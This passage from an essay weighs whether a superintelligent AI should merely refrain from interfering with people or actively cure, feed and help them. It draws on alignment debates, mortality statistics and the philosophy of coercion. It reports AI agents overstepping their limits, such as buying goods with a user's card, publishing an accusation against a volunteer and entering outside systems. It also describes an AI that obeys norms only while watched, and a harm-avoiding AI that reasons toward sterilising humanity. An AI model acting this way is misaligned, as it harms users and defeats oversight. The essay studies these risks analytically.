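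Davidad's main reason is that a model which has learned from all of human literature already has a pretty good idea of what it means to be good, which would take an enormous amount of information to specify by hand. If he is right, care may not be much harder to get into an AI than restraint, and there is less reason to settle for a short list of conditions. Vals objects that many users report regular lies or mistakes even from the models davidad admires most. Davidad replies that a model can be drawn toward good values without having fully reached them.

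He also expects independent minds to discover and broadly agree on principles that favour non-coercion, though his grounds are very speculative. He imagines minds in different possible worlds that can influence each other only by predicting and simulating one another. None of them can invade another's world, so he thinks they could only form a coalition on terms that benefit everyone. But an AI on Earth could invade people's homes, so it would respect them only if it applied the coalition's terms to its neighbours too. A commenter called the theory a promissory note and asked whether the largest such coalition would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

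Davidad now gives separateness less importance as well. He thinks treating individuals as if they don't overlap is a useful approximation, but that all value and meaning come from the overlap. He also thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of the far future. An AI with these views might never coerce anyone, but it might not see much point in leaving people to themselves.

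### Too many ways to care

Soares worries that an AI could interpret people's preferences in very many ways, and he has the same worry about what counts as an agent and what it means to do right by one. He expects an AI's ideas about both to differ from human ones, and he thinks most versions of "caring" about weak agents don't end with humans still around.

Nesov thinks part of the trouble is the language of preferences, which leads people to ask how to intervene well instead of which options an AI could offer without manipulating anyone. A constraint against interference rules out some of the worst interpretations of caring about people. One participant in the debate imagines an AI that copies everyone's mental state and fills the universe with copies frozen in a moment of bliss. This might count as caring about people, but hardly as leaving them alone. An AI under this constraint would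 still have to decide who counts as a person, what belongs to them and when they have consented, and it could get any of these wrong.

But an AI might not need exactly the right interpretation of kindness. Another participant points out that somebody who wants to do right by fish may not know whether to make them happy, keep them in surroundings like their natural ones, or interfere with them as little as possible. Some option is probably still better than killing the fish by all three standards. For humans, being left on an intact Earth might be such an option.

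Another commenter worries more about what happens to an AI's kindness after it has thought for a long time. The commenter expects to stop giving special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022, and to care as much or more about others that could have existed instead. People once thought it important to do things for the gods in the sky. Most of their descendants don't feel they abandoned a value when they stopped, because they no longer think the idea of gods describes anything real. The commenter thinks the concepts "existing", "weak" and "preferences" might look just as confused to a superintelligence.

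Christiano replied that this is as much a claim about humans as about AIs, and that he doesn't believe humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Someone else argued that an AI that started out even slightly kind wouldn't choose a way of reflecting that it expected to have horrifying results. The first commenter answered that the results would horrify the people watching, but not the AI.

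Nesov's constraint seems as vulnerable to this as Christiano's kindness. It protects people because they already exist, and the commenter expects that distinction to disappear. The constraint would last longer in an AI that refused to reason its way out of it, but developers would then have to instil that refusal too.

### How avoiding harm could lead to extinction

A rule against harm sounds like the safest thing to give an AI. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that it could lead an AI to want humanity to die out. He begins with the common view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. From there, the argument goes:

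1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless they do dramatically more good than harm.
4. The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

A rule that counts harms more heavily than benefits can forbid creating a person even if their life would be mostly good. Suppose a life contains 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and harms count ten times as much as benefits. The pain then counts for 100, so it is wrong to create the person. If harms counted only twice as much, the pain would count for 20 and having the child would be fine. But D'Alessandro notes that the closer harms and benefits come to counting equally, the more the AI is simply trying to produce the best outcome and the less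 it is following the original rule.

An AI that accepted the argument might only refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off, but D'Alessandro describes several ways it could go further. It might expect humans to use it to settle the galaxy or create digital minds, which could bring 10²³ or even 10³⁸ new beings into existence. If it wanted to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole future, killing or disabling the 10¹⁰ people alive today would seem clearly better than helping to create so many beings. Even if it refused to commit any wrong to achieve that aim, it might decide that painlessly sterilising everyone was permissible. It could also persuade a few powerful leaders that having children is wrong, or buy up much of what civilisation depends on and charge prices that made children unaffordable.

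Almost anything an AI does has some chance of killing somebody, so adding a rule such as "never kill people" would stop the AI from acting at all if the rule forbade every risk. If the rule permits risks below some threshold, the AI needs a further principle for choosing between two forbidden acts, for example when it has to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. Small risks also add up. If each act may carry a risk of up to 1%, an AI could take a hundred independent risks of 0.9% and have about a 60% chance of killing someone. D'Alessandro says that no theory of how to combine absolute prohibitions with risk has gained wide acceptance.

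D'Alessandro's argument is more of a problem for harm avoidance than for non-interference. Sterilising people against their will clearly interferes with them, however much pain it prevents. He thinks a libertarian version of deontology, based on self-ownership and a duty not to interfere, may avoid at least some of the trouble, because creating a child isn't obviously a way of using the child impermissibly. But persuading leaders and buying up resources could be compatible with that duty. He also mentions that an AI would have to interfere with hobbyists who engineer deadly viruses in their garages to protect everyone else. He doubts that there is a simple route to safety here.

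### Neighbours who like paperclips

The arguments so far favor boundaries because they are simpler than welfare, or good enough for survival. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, values them for their own sake. Clippy is a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian would also have a reason to kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. He hopes that most humans would not do this, and he attributes the difference to what he calls niceness, which involves giving some weight to what others want because they want it. On this view, if aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them.

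Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on making paperclips and storing them in their garages. A liberal would say that this is their own business, just as collecting stamps would be. He thinks it would probably also be right to leave a peaceful alien civilisation of paperclip-makers mostly alone, even if we had the power to make it more fun. He would still consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all the galaxies became paperclips, but he thinks losing a competition for unclaimed galaxies is very different from having somebody kill you and take your belongings.

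If Carlsmith is right, leaving people alone matters in itself, not just as a lesser substitute for helping them. An AI that forced people to live better lives would fail to respect something that matters, even if it made them happier. But this also makes the target more complicated. People don't tolerate torture in a private garage, and they disagree about how much control parents should have over their children. Carlsmith isn't sure whether wild animals have rights to their territory. His kind of niceness also includes helping others when doing so requires little sacrifice. He doesn't claim that this ethic is natural enough for many kinds of agents to converge on it. The human version, with all its exceptions, might be no simpler for an AI to learn than human welfare.

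Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky expects a constrained AI to pursue the "nearest unblocked neighbor" of a forbidden plan, meaning the most similar plan that the constraints still allow. For example, an AI that may not enter people's homes might buy all the roads to them. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* suggests limiting the AI's goals instead, so that it never pursues anything as open-ended as maximising profit. Its author isn't sure whether this would be technically easier than alignment. A reader asked whether one restrained AI could write a detailed plan for maximising profit, and a second could then have the modest goal of carrying it out.

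Even an AI that sincerely respected boundaries might lose out to others that didn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks an AI could be very capable and still have lasting preferences about following norms, as humans do. But an AI that cared only about the distant future could follow the same norms while others were watching and break them when it could get away with it. It could also copy itself instead of winning allies by being trustworthy. Another commenter replied that two AIs could jointly build a third to carry out a deal between them and gradually hand it their resources. Humans could take part in such a deal only if they still had resources to hand over.

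The same pressure could wear away a slight concern for humans. A comment on *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* argues that an AI can survive competition either by having values that favour survival or by being a good enough strategist. On this view, less of this concern would disappear if only a few generations of AIs came before patient and highly rational ones.

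### What AI agents do now

Today's AI agents, which carry out tasks on people's behalf, often do more than they were asked to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 failures recorded in two public databases of AI incidents and classified 261 of them as "boundary violations", in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. A journalist asked one agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. After a volunteer rejected another agent's code because an AI had written it, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

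Giving the agents more autonomy made little difference to the share of failures that involved boundary violations. It was about 38% both when a person took part at every step (170 of 453 incidents) and when the agent took the lead (91 of 242). But Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover only reported failures and don't show how common each kind is. The databases also don't record how often agents noticed a limit and stopped.

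These boundaries also surround a task, not a person. In one of the 261 incidents, a student asked a program to make her photo look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The program did more than she asked, but it may only have misinterpreted her request.

More serious cases occurred in 2026, when AI agents pursuing tasks entered outside computer systems, crossing the boundaries of people who had never dealt with them. This suggests that training an AI to complete tasks doesn't automatically teach it to respect boundaries, and may even teach it to cross them when that helps finish the task.

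Neither the incidents nor the study compares respect for boundaries with care for welfare, so they can't show which is easier to get into an AI. They are also weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Today's agents sometimes cross a boundary because they misunderstand their instructions or their situation, and a superintelligence would probably make fewer such mistakes. If it crossed a boundary, the more likely reason would be that it didn't care about the boundary. Better behaviour from today's agents would be weak evidence too, because people can still shut them down. An agent that stays within its limits while people can stop it might not do so once nobody can.

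## What would people still suffer if an AI only refrained from harming them?

An AI could fulfill every duty not to harm people and still do nothing about disease, hunger or war. Suppose a superintelligence took over tomorrow, left people as they were, and went off to use the rest of the universe. Many people would hardly notice, but anyone dying of something it could have cured would have reason to wish it had helped.

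### A year of ordinary deaths

About 61 million people died in 2023, or 167,000 a day, according to the World Health Organization's annual *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, caused 74% of those deaths, up from 58% in 2000, according to the *Public health round-up* (2026) in the organization's journal. That is about 45 million people.

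Officials don't count deaths from ageing as such. CP24's *Progress slowing significantly against non-communicable diseases, WHO warns* (2025) puts deaths from these diseases at 43 million a year, 18 million of them before the age of 70. The 25 million deaths at 70 or older are about 40% of all deaths. Ageing probably accounts for between 40% and 74% of all deaths, since a heart attack at 65 usually has something to do with age too.

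UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that about 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, nearly half of them newborns. It adds that cheap, proven measures could prevent most of these deaths. An AI therefore wouldn't have to discover anything new to save most of these children.

The World Bank counts roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, which it now defines as living on less than $3 a day. In 2022, 1.6 billion people were living in poverty or fell into it because of health care costs, according to UNB's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026).

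People would still die from disease, war and murder. Disease kills far more people than war does. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024, not counting people who died of hunger or disease because of the fighting. Murderers kill over 400,000 people a year, according to the United Nations. Together, organised violence and murder account for about 1% of all deaths.

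People left alone would keep making progress. Deaths of children under five have fallen by more than half since 2000, although UNICEF finds that progress has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. People might eventually cure most diseases themselves, but if the AI stopped them from building a second superintelligence, they would have to do it without the tool most likely to speed up the work.

### Rare catastrophes

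Humanity could also die out from natural causes, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), using little more than the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the chance of surviving that long is

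(1 − μ)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−200,000μ).

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also below 1 in 87,000, since at that rate they would have had about a 10% chance. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

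Their method can't put an upper limit on the risk from dangers that earlier humans never faced. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed at the chance of various dangers causing an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He gave all natural risks together about 1 in 10,000, nuclear war about 1 in 1,000 and engineered pandemics about 1 in 30. The last two are personal judgements with no long record behind them, and could easily be several times too high or too low. But if he is even roughly right, people left alone have much more to fear from each other than from asteroids. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI higher still, at 1 in 10, and people left alone by one AI might still face others.

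A catastrophe can be terrible without threatening the whole species. WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people than expected died between 2020 and 2023, during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is about three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported.

### Which harms come from outside?

An AI that only refrained from harming people would prevent none of this suffering. Guarding people's boundaries would prevent some of it, but that goes beyond refraining from harm. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* includes the view that defending boundaries takes a "watchman" who can credibly threaten force.

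According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), davidad expects such an AI to stop violence and pandemics but not cancer, because removing a tumour would conflict with the rule that the AI should preserve the patient's boundary.

War, murder and engineered viruses harm people from outside the body, as do asteroids, which no one sends. Heart disease and dementia mostly develop inside it. So do many of the problems that kill newborns. Complications of premature birth cause 36% of newborn deaths, and complications during labour cause 21%. Hunger is different because the harm comes from food not entering the body. In Sudan, where the *Public health round-up* describes a growing risk of famine, an AI that only guarded people's boundaries could stop the fighting, but it would have no reason to do anything about a drought that affects around half the country.

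The Global Burden of Disease project measures how many years of healthy life people lose to illness, disability and early death. Its *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports a total of 2.8 billion years for 2023. Noncommunicable diseases account for 64% of that. Infections, malnutrition and problems around birth account for 24%, and injuries for 11%. Even if a guardian prevented everything in the last two groups, nearly two thirds of the loss would remain. And it couldn't prevent everything in those groups, because they include hunger, premature births, falls and suicides.

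But some diseases inside a person are caused by something from outside. *The global burden, trends and cross-region inequities of non-communicable diseases* attributes about 308,000 deaths from cancers of the lung and airways in 2019, and 1.3 million from heart disease, to fine particles in outdoor air. A virus that people catch from each other causes almost all cervical cancer. An AI could therefore prevent some cancers that davidad's rule wouldn't let it cure. To prevent those caused by air pollution, it would have to stop a lot of driving and burning, which is the problem Railton found with treating pollution as a trespass.

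Davidad's other example, a pandemic, may not count as a violation by Critch's measure. People breathe viruses in, much as the woman in the earlier example eats her poisoned soup, so the measure may show no infiltration when somebody catches one. To count a pandemic as a violation, the AI needs a looser idea of a boundary, closer to ordinary skin. Once the virus is inside, the patient is in the same position as someone with cancer.

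Davidad meant his rules to last only a few weeks, so they don't imply that he thought cancer deaths were unimportant. Cancer kills roughly half a million people in three weeks, which is terrible but a small number compared with everybody. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. Davidad has since changed his aim. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes how he proposed the bodhisattva as a model for AI in 2026. In Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to free all beings from suffering, so an AI like that would be unlikely to leave people to their illnesses.

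### The rest of the universe

People would also lose everything beyond the Earth. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at a time, assuming 10 billion people per star. He calculated that for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of losing this future by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years.

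Bostrom usually defines an existential catastrophe to include anything that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. By that definition, people left alone on Earth would have suffered one, even if the AI never hurt anybody.

Whether this matters depends on what one cares about. If it is good to create happy people, and better to create more, a humanity of 10 billion would be left with one part in 10 trillion of what it might have had. If only the interests of existing people count, nobody has lost those other lives, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Some people alive today might still mind never being able to visit another star, and those who care about human achievement might mind on behalf of the species. Many others don't want to leave the Earth and wouldn't feel they had lost anything.

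### What waiting costs the living

People who care only about those already alive could still lose a lot if an AI refused to help. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes their point of view and asks how soon anyone should launch a superintelligence. He compares launching one to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die during the operation but will probably die of the disease without it.

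In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should launch at 97%, because waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer. But by his count, around 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. In most versions of his model, the best delay is between a few months and several years, and it gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because the old and sick may not live through a long delay, and people whose lives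 are hard have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

Even very old people often seem to want more time. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

Bostrom's simple model has two outcomes after a launch, and non-interference would be a third. Suppose the AI kills everyone with probability x, leaves them alone with probability y, and cures them with probability z. People who are left alone get the same 40 years they would have had without it. Launching then raises life expectancy only if

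1,400z + 40y > 40.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to z > x/34. A 34% chance of extinction would be worth taking only if the chance of a cure were above 1%. The chance of being left alone drops out. However high it is, it can't justify any risk, because people would have had those years anyway.

The model is easy to misuse. It gives no weight to future generations, and Bostrom warns in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors. One commenter on the paper defends the focus on living people because almost all political debate is about them. Another thinks that leaving out everybody else makes the exercise about as useful as adopting the outlook of a sociopath. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds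 that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But these objections are about how much risk to accept for a cure. They don't make the cure less valuable or justify an AI in withholding one it already has.

### When rescue takes almost nothing

Many people agree with Singer about the child in the pond but not about where his principle leads. There is always another child to save, so someone who keeps giving as long as each gift is worth more to the recipient than to them will end up giving away most of what they own. A more modest principle, the duty of easy rescue, requires people to save others only when they can do so with little risk or sacrifice. French and German law punish people who could safely have helped someone in danger and didn't, but most American states impose no such general duty.

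These two principles differ greatly for a person but are almost the same for an established superintelligence, which could rescue everyone long before the sacrifice became large. Much of medicine is knowledge, and an AI that had worked out how to cure a disease could reuse that knowledge for other patients.

A bystander who doesn't rescue a child drowning in a pond might not have noticed the child, might be unable to swim, or might expect the lifeguard to go in. An AI that watched people closely enough to avoid harming them would know that they were dying, and nobody would be in a better position to help. It might have a reasonable excuse in its first months, when stopping to help could lose it a race against a rival, but not after it had won.

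Nozick would say that even this AI had violated nobody's rights. One can agree and still think very badly of a man who lets a child drown to keep his shoes dry.

An unaligned AI might not care what anyone thought of it. In that case, the argument applies to its developers, if they could choose between building an AI that rescues people and one that only leaves them alone. They might reasonably prefer restraint if they weren't sure they could build a rescuer that wouldn't kill everyone. This is roughly why davidad was willing to leave cancer out. But it is only a reason to start with restraint, and it gets weaker as developers learn to build something better.

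### People who would rather do it themselves

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky explains why people might not want a superintelligence to solve their problems. He imagines an AI that wants you to make at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, you were going to end up with a million dollars no matter what you did, even though you earned nearly all of it yourself.

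Now suppose the AI gives everyone a flat million dollars and you earn your $999,750 on top of that. It has given you far more money, but Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered less, because every dollar you earn adds to what you end up with. He worries about help that breaks the connection between people's choices and what happens to them, and about help so reliable that people stop trying. He wants to actually steer his own life, not just believe that he is steering it.

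He suggests that instead of staying away, the AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to learn and use, but "free of meddling gods beyond that". People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying to it for an exception. One reader doubted that rules good enough to improve human life could be that simple, and thought they might have to be so complicated that they amounted to an alien mind running the world.

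Yudkowsky also makes an important exception. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure, as long as somebody did. For him, the effort is part of the point of earning a living, but not of curing cancer. Some cancer researchers might be sad to see an AI finish their life's work, but few would probably want their patients to wait.

A dying child is an even harder case for anyone who thinks people should solve their own problems. Suppose a three-year-old has malaria and will die tonight unless the AI steps in. She hasn't chosen to rely on her own strength, and if she dies she will never get the chance. Any benefit from the AI's restraint goes to other people, such as the scientists who might one day get rid of malaria themselves. They may have a real interest in doing that, but she would die because the AI left it to them.

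Nearly all parents would beg for the cure. If her parents instead called this a matter for the family, they would be making a claim that societies already limit. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of their children, and courts regularly order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds.

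A subtler objection is that parents' efforts would matter less if an AI saved every child regardless of what anyone did. That is true, but it has already largely happened in rich countries. According to UNICEF, nine infectious diseases cause 54% of young children's deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but only 9% in Europe and North America. Parents in Europe rarely have to nurse a child through malaria any more, and they don't seem to feel that they have lost anything.

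So the value of self-reliance is a good reason for an AI to stay out of people's careers, politics and friendships, but in medicine it is a reason to ask before helping. An adult with cancer could turn down the cure, and a town could decide to run its own hospital. A newborn whose mother died in childbirth, however, can't be asked, and there may be nobody else to ask before it is too late. The AI would have to decide by itself what was good for the child, and non-interference was meant to avoid such decisions.

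## Can an AI give people resources without interfering with them?

Unlike newborns, most people can be asked first whether they want an AI's help. One participant in the debate between Soares and Christiano assumed that an AI spending a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences would give them a small utopia, in which everyone now alive could live a long and happy life. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 50 kilowatts per person, about twenty times what people use now. But the AI would have to give that energy to somebody, which would involve it in people's lives in ways that sparing them wouldn't.

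### What a gift requires

An AI can spare everyone in a country without taking a position on its government. But to deliver the country's share of the energy, it has to choose whom to deal with. If it deals with the government, a dictator may gain sole control of a power supply. If it deals with each citizen directly, it bypasses elected parliaments as well as dictators. In a civil war, both sides would insist that the AI deal with them.

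The AI would also have to know more about people, because to give them something useful, it has to know what they would do with it. The same 50 kilowatts could heat a greenhouse or help run a weapons factory.

Non-interference also takes some attention, because the AI has to keep its solar collectors out of the way and its mining machines away from towns. But it can do this mostly by watching its own machines, while an AI that gives people resources has to keep watching the people to see whether the gift is helping them.

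A gift can also affect people who never wanted it. If humanity used all that energy on Earth, the waste heat would equal about 0.2% of the sunlight the planet receives. By Drescher's figures, this would warm the Earth by roughly 0.16°C, even for people who had refused their share. The social effects would probably be larger. People with almost free energy might move, stop working or have more children, and their grandchildren would grow up wanting different things. An AI that could foresee all this would be choosing between those futures when it chose the gift.

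### Power before wisdom

Soares thinks a helper could easily ruin people by giving them the power they want before they have the wisdom to use it. A helper also has to decide whether to follow the wishes people state, the wishes their behaviour reveals, or the wishes they would have after thinking for much longer, because these differ.

His clearest example is a baby, which wants milk and warmth but has never wanted to learn to read, or to become an adult who wants different things. A helper that granted only the baby's actual wishes might keep it a baby forever. To let it grow up, the helper would have to rely on a view about what is good for babies, and the baby has no such view. Soares thinks adults are in a milder version of this position because their preferences aren't very consistent.

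Adults can at least say yes or no, but that may not protect them from Soares's run of welcome gifts. As a toy model, suppose a woman's outlook is a number from 0 to 100. She accepts any gift that moves her by 5 points, but she would refuse to become someone more than 30 points from where she is now. If she starts at 0, after seven gifts she is at 35, which she would have refused at the start. After twenty she is at 100, without having refused a single gift. Ordinary life can do this to people too, since plenty of 20-year-olds would be appalled by who they will be at 60. But a superintelligence could determine where she ends up by choosing the order of the gifts.

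A LessWrong commenter describes two rules that a helper might follow. Let Pₜ be what people want at time t, and F(t, P) how well the world at that time satisfies the wants P. The helper could maximise the expected total of either

F(t, Pₜ) or F(t, P₀).

The first rule counts whatever people want at each moment, so it gives a powerful AI a reason to change their wants into ones it can satisfy more easily. The second counts only what they wanted at the start, so it locks in their present wants, including the terrible ones. The commenter points out that a weak helper following either rule would look like a kind one. Someone replied that real niceness involves taking into account that people often want their preferences to keep evolving. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which changes are people's own when an AI keeps creating the circumstances that lead to them.

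Christiano thinks a helper can avoid disaster without solving this problem, because ordinary respect already includes self-determination and dropping help that turns out to be unwelcome. He imagines creatures wondering what humans will do to them. One hopes humans will let them live their lives using a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure humans will have strong opinions about the creatures' society and transform it in a way about as bad as murder. Christiano thinks some unreflective utilitarians might do that, but most people would consult the creatures first.

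This is a good answer to the fear of a helper that ignores complaints, but a weaker one to Soares, because nobody in his example complains. Self-determination involves more than being able to object. The woman in the toy model would be much safer if the AI gave her one gift and then waited for her to decide what she wanted next, if anything. She might still reach 100, but the AI wouldn't have planned how she got there.

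### When an offer is a threat

An AI could leave these decisions to people by making offers they are free to refuse. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Many philosophers think that only threats coerce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of the standard account, which Robert Nozick set out in 1969. In this version, P coerces Q out of an action if P, aiming to prevent it, credibly tells Q that the action will bring a consequence that makes it the worse choice, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence.

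Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer again depends on the baseline. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip one beating if the slave does as he is told. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the slave would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer always uses the moral baseline, and adds that a threat coerces only if the victim has no reasonable choice but to give in.

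Suppose an AI will cure anyone's cancer if they promise never to work on building another AI. People with cancer usually don't have a superintelligence to cure them, so by the first baseline this is an offer. But if the AI has a duty to rescue people when it can do so easily, the patients ought to get the cure anyway, and the AI is threatening to withhold it.

David Zimmerman thinks offers can coerce too. In his example, an employer on an island offers a destitute person a job that pays barely enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman compares it with what the person could have had if the employer hadn't interfered. An AI that had banned rival AIs would be in a similar position, because it would have taken away the tool most likely to help people find the cure themselves. It could reply that without the ban, a rival AI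 might have killed them.

On Joan McGregor's account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, if it can influence whether something terrible happens to them, and if it takes advantage of this. How the stronger party got its advantage doesn't matter. By that standard, almost any bargain a superintelligence struck with humans over medicine would be coercive. Others would call some of these bargains exploitation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that McGregor's dispute with Zimmerman may be more about words than substance.

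An AI could avoid most of these problems by attaching no conditions. But people would also have to believe that it was safe to refuse. Kiener reports an argument that prisoners may feel unable to refuse any request or offer, because the guards control so much of their lives. People might feel the same about a free gift from a superintelligence. It could promise not to punish them for refusing, but a dishonest AI would make the same promise. A long record of people refusing and coming to no harm would be more convincing. People would also need to be able to live without the gift, which they couldn't do if the AI already ran their farms and hospitals.

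Sometimes information is all that people need. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger that he will fall, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A superintelligence would more often be certain that the bridge was going to collapse, but it would also nearly always have time to warn him. Mill's exceptions are more worrying, because any adult might seem too absorbed to think properly by a superintelligence's standards. Mill also finds it hard to decide how free people should be to give advice they profit from, and an AI may well have a stake in what people choose.

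### The invitation you can't un-receive

Even an offer that people can safely refuse may leave them worse off. In *Against the Right to Die*, David Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before you are invited, you stay away from your host's table by default. Afterwards, you can stay away only by refusing. You may go because refusing would be awkward, and still wish that nobody had asked you. Similarly, a night cashier who can't open the safe is in less danger, because robbers have no reason to threaten them.

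Velleman applies this to euthanasia. He thinks a right to die would harm some patients even if they never chose wrongly. Once doctors offer death as an option, a patient who stays alive does so by choice, and relatives who are tired or short of money can expect a justification. Some patients might then reasonably choose to die, although they would have been better off without the offer. Asking them first whether they want the offer doesn't help, because the question has the same effect.

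He isn't arguing against choice in general, and he accepts that many people welcome an invitation. But his argument is a problem for anyone who thinks an AI can't interfere with people by giving them more options.

### Who could accept a cure for ageing?

Suppose an AI offers everyone a free and safe cure for ageing, with no conditions. This reverses Velleman's case, because the offer makes dying of old age a choice. People who refuse the cure may have to explain to their children why they are going to die at 85, which nobody has to do today. The philosopher John Davis, who has written a book about life extension, asks whether refusing life extension would count as suicide.

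It is hard even to find out whether people want such a cure. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 American adults would pause their biological age if they could, but only 9% see ageing as a medical condition that science should try to treat. For *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could stay in optimal health forever. About 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. The length of life people wanted didn't predict whether they would take drugs that might slow ageing.

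People's answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) found that promising good health shifted answers toward longer lives by an order of magnitude. An AI that understood people well could probably get a large majority for or against the cure by choosing how to describe it, without saying anything false.

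Since people disagree about the cure, someone has to choose how the decision gets made. If everyone had to agree, one person could keep all the others from having it, and if a majority could ban it, 51% of people could keep it from the other 49%. Letting each person choose seems fairest, but those choices would affect everybody. People have roughly 130 million babies a year. If births stayed at that level and everyone had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying, the population would double in about 65 years.

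A society might respond by limiting births. In McKeever's survey, 20% would accept stricter limits on having children if people could live past 120, while a quarter thought no trade-off acceptable. Davis discusses a policy called Forced Choice, under which people could extend their lives only if they agreed to limit how many children they had. An extract in Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* defends it with Mill's principle that society may restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others, including those who can't afford a longer life or don't want one. *The Haves, the Have-nots, and the Will-nots* (2019), a review of Davis's book, is named after the groups whose interests he weighs. If an AI gave the cure away, there would be no Have-nots, but Will-nots would still live in a society that other people's choices had transformed.

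Some of the changes would happen within families. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* considers the suggestion that people could try a longer life and stop if they didn't like it. It imagines someone aged 225 telling a spouse of 190 years that death has become preferable to life together. At present, a marriage can end in death without either partner having chosen it. It could also hurt if a husband took the cure and his wife refused it from the start. People may feel pressure to take the cure even where few want it. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* found in 2013 that most Americans wouldn't want treatments that let them live decades longer, but about two thirds thought most other people would.

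Children are an easier case than they seem, because the AI could wait to offer them a cure for ageing until they were old enough to decide. A ten-year-old doesn't need the cure yet, unlike a child with malaria, who may die tonight. If the cure worked only when given in infancy, parents would have to choose, and if they wrongly refused, the child could lose centuries of life.

Offering the cure to individuals seems better than withholding it. People who refuse it may lose a way of life they value, but that seems a smaller loss than the deaths of people who are never offered it. The AI would still be interfering, because it would be changing the terms on which everybody lives. By approaching individuals, it would also have already decided that this was not a matter for governments.

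### Giving once, standing by, or waiting for a request

The AI could publish the recipe for the cure and leave. It would then have no continuing hold over anyone, because it couldn't threaten to take the recipe back. But it would have to judge in advance what people could handle, and it wouldn't be there to help if they got the dose wrong or mishandled the politics. This approach suits a cure better than it suits a new energy source that could also be used to make bombs.

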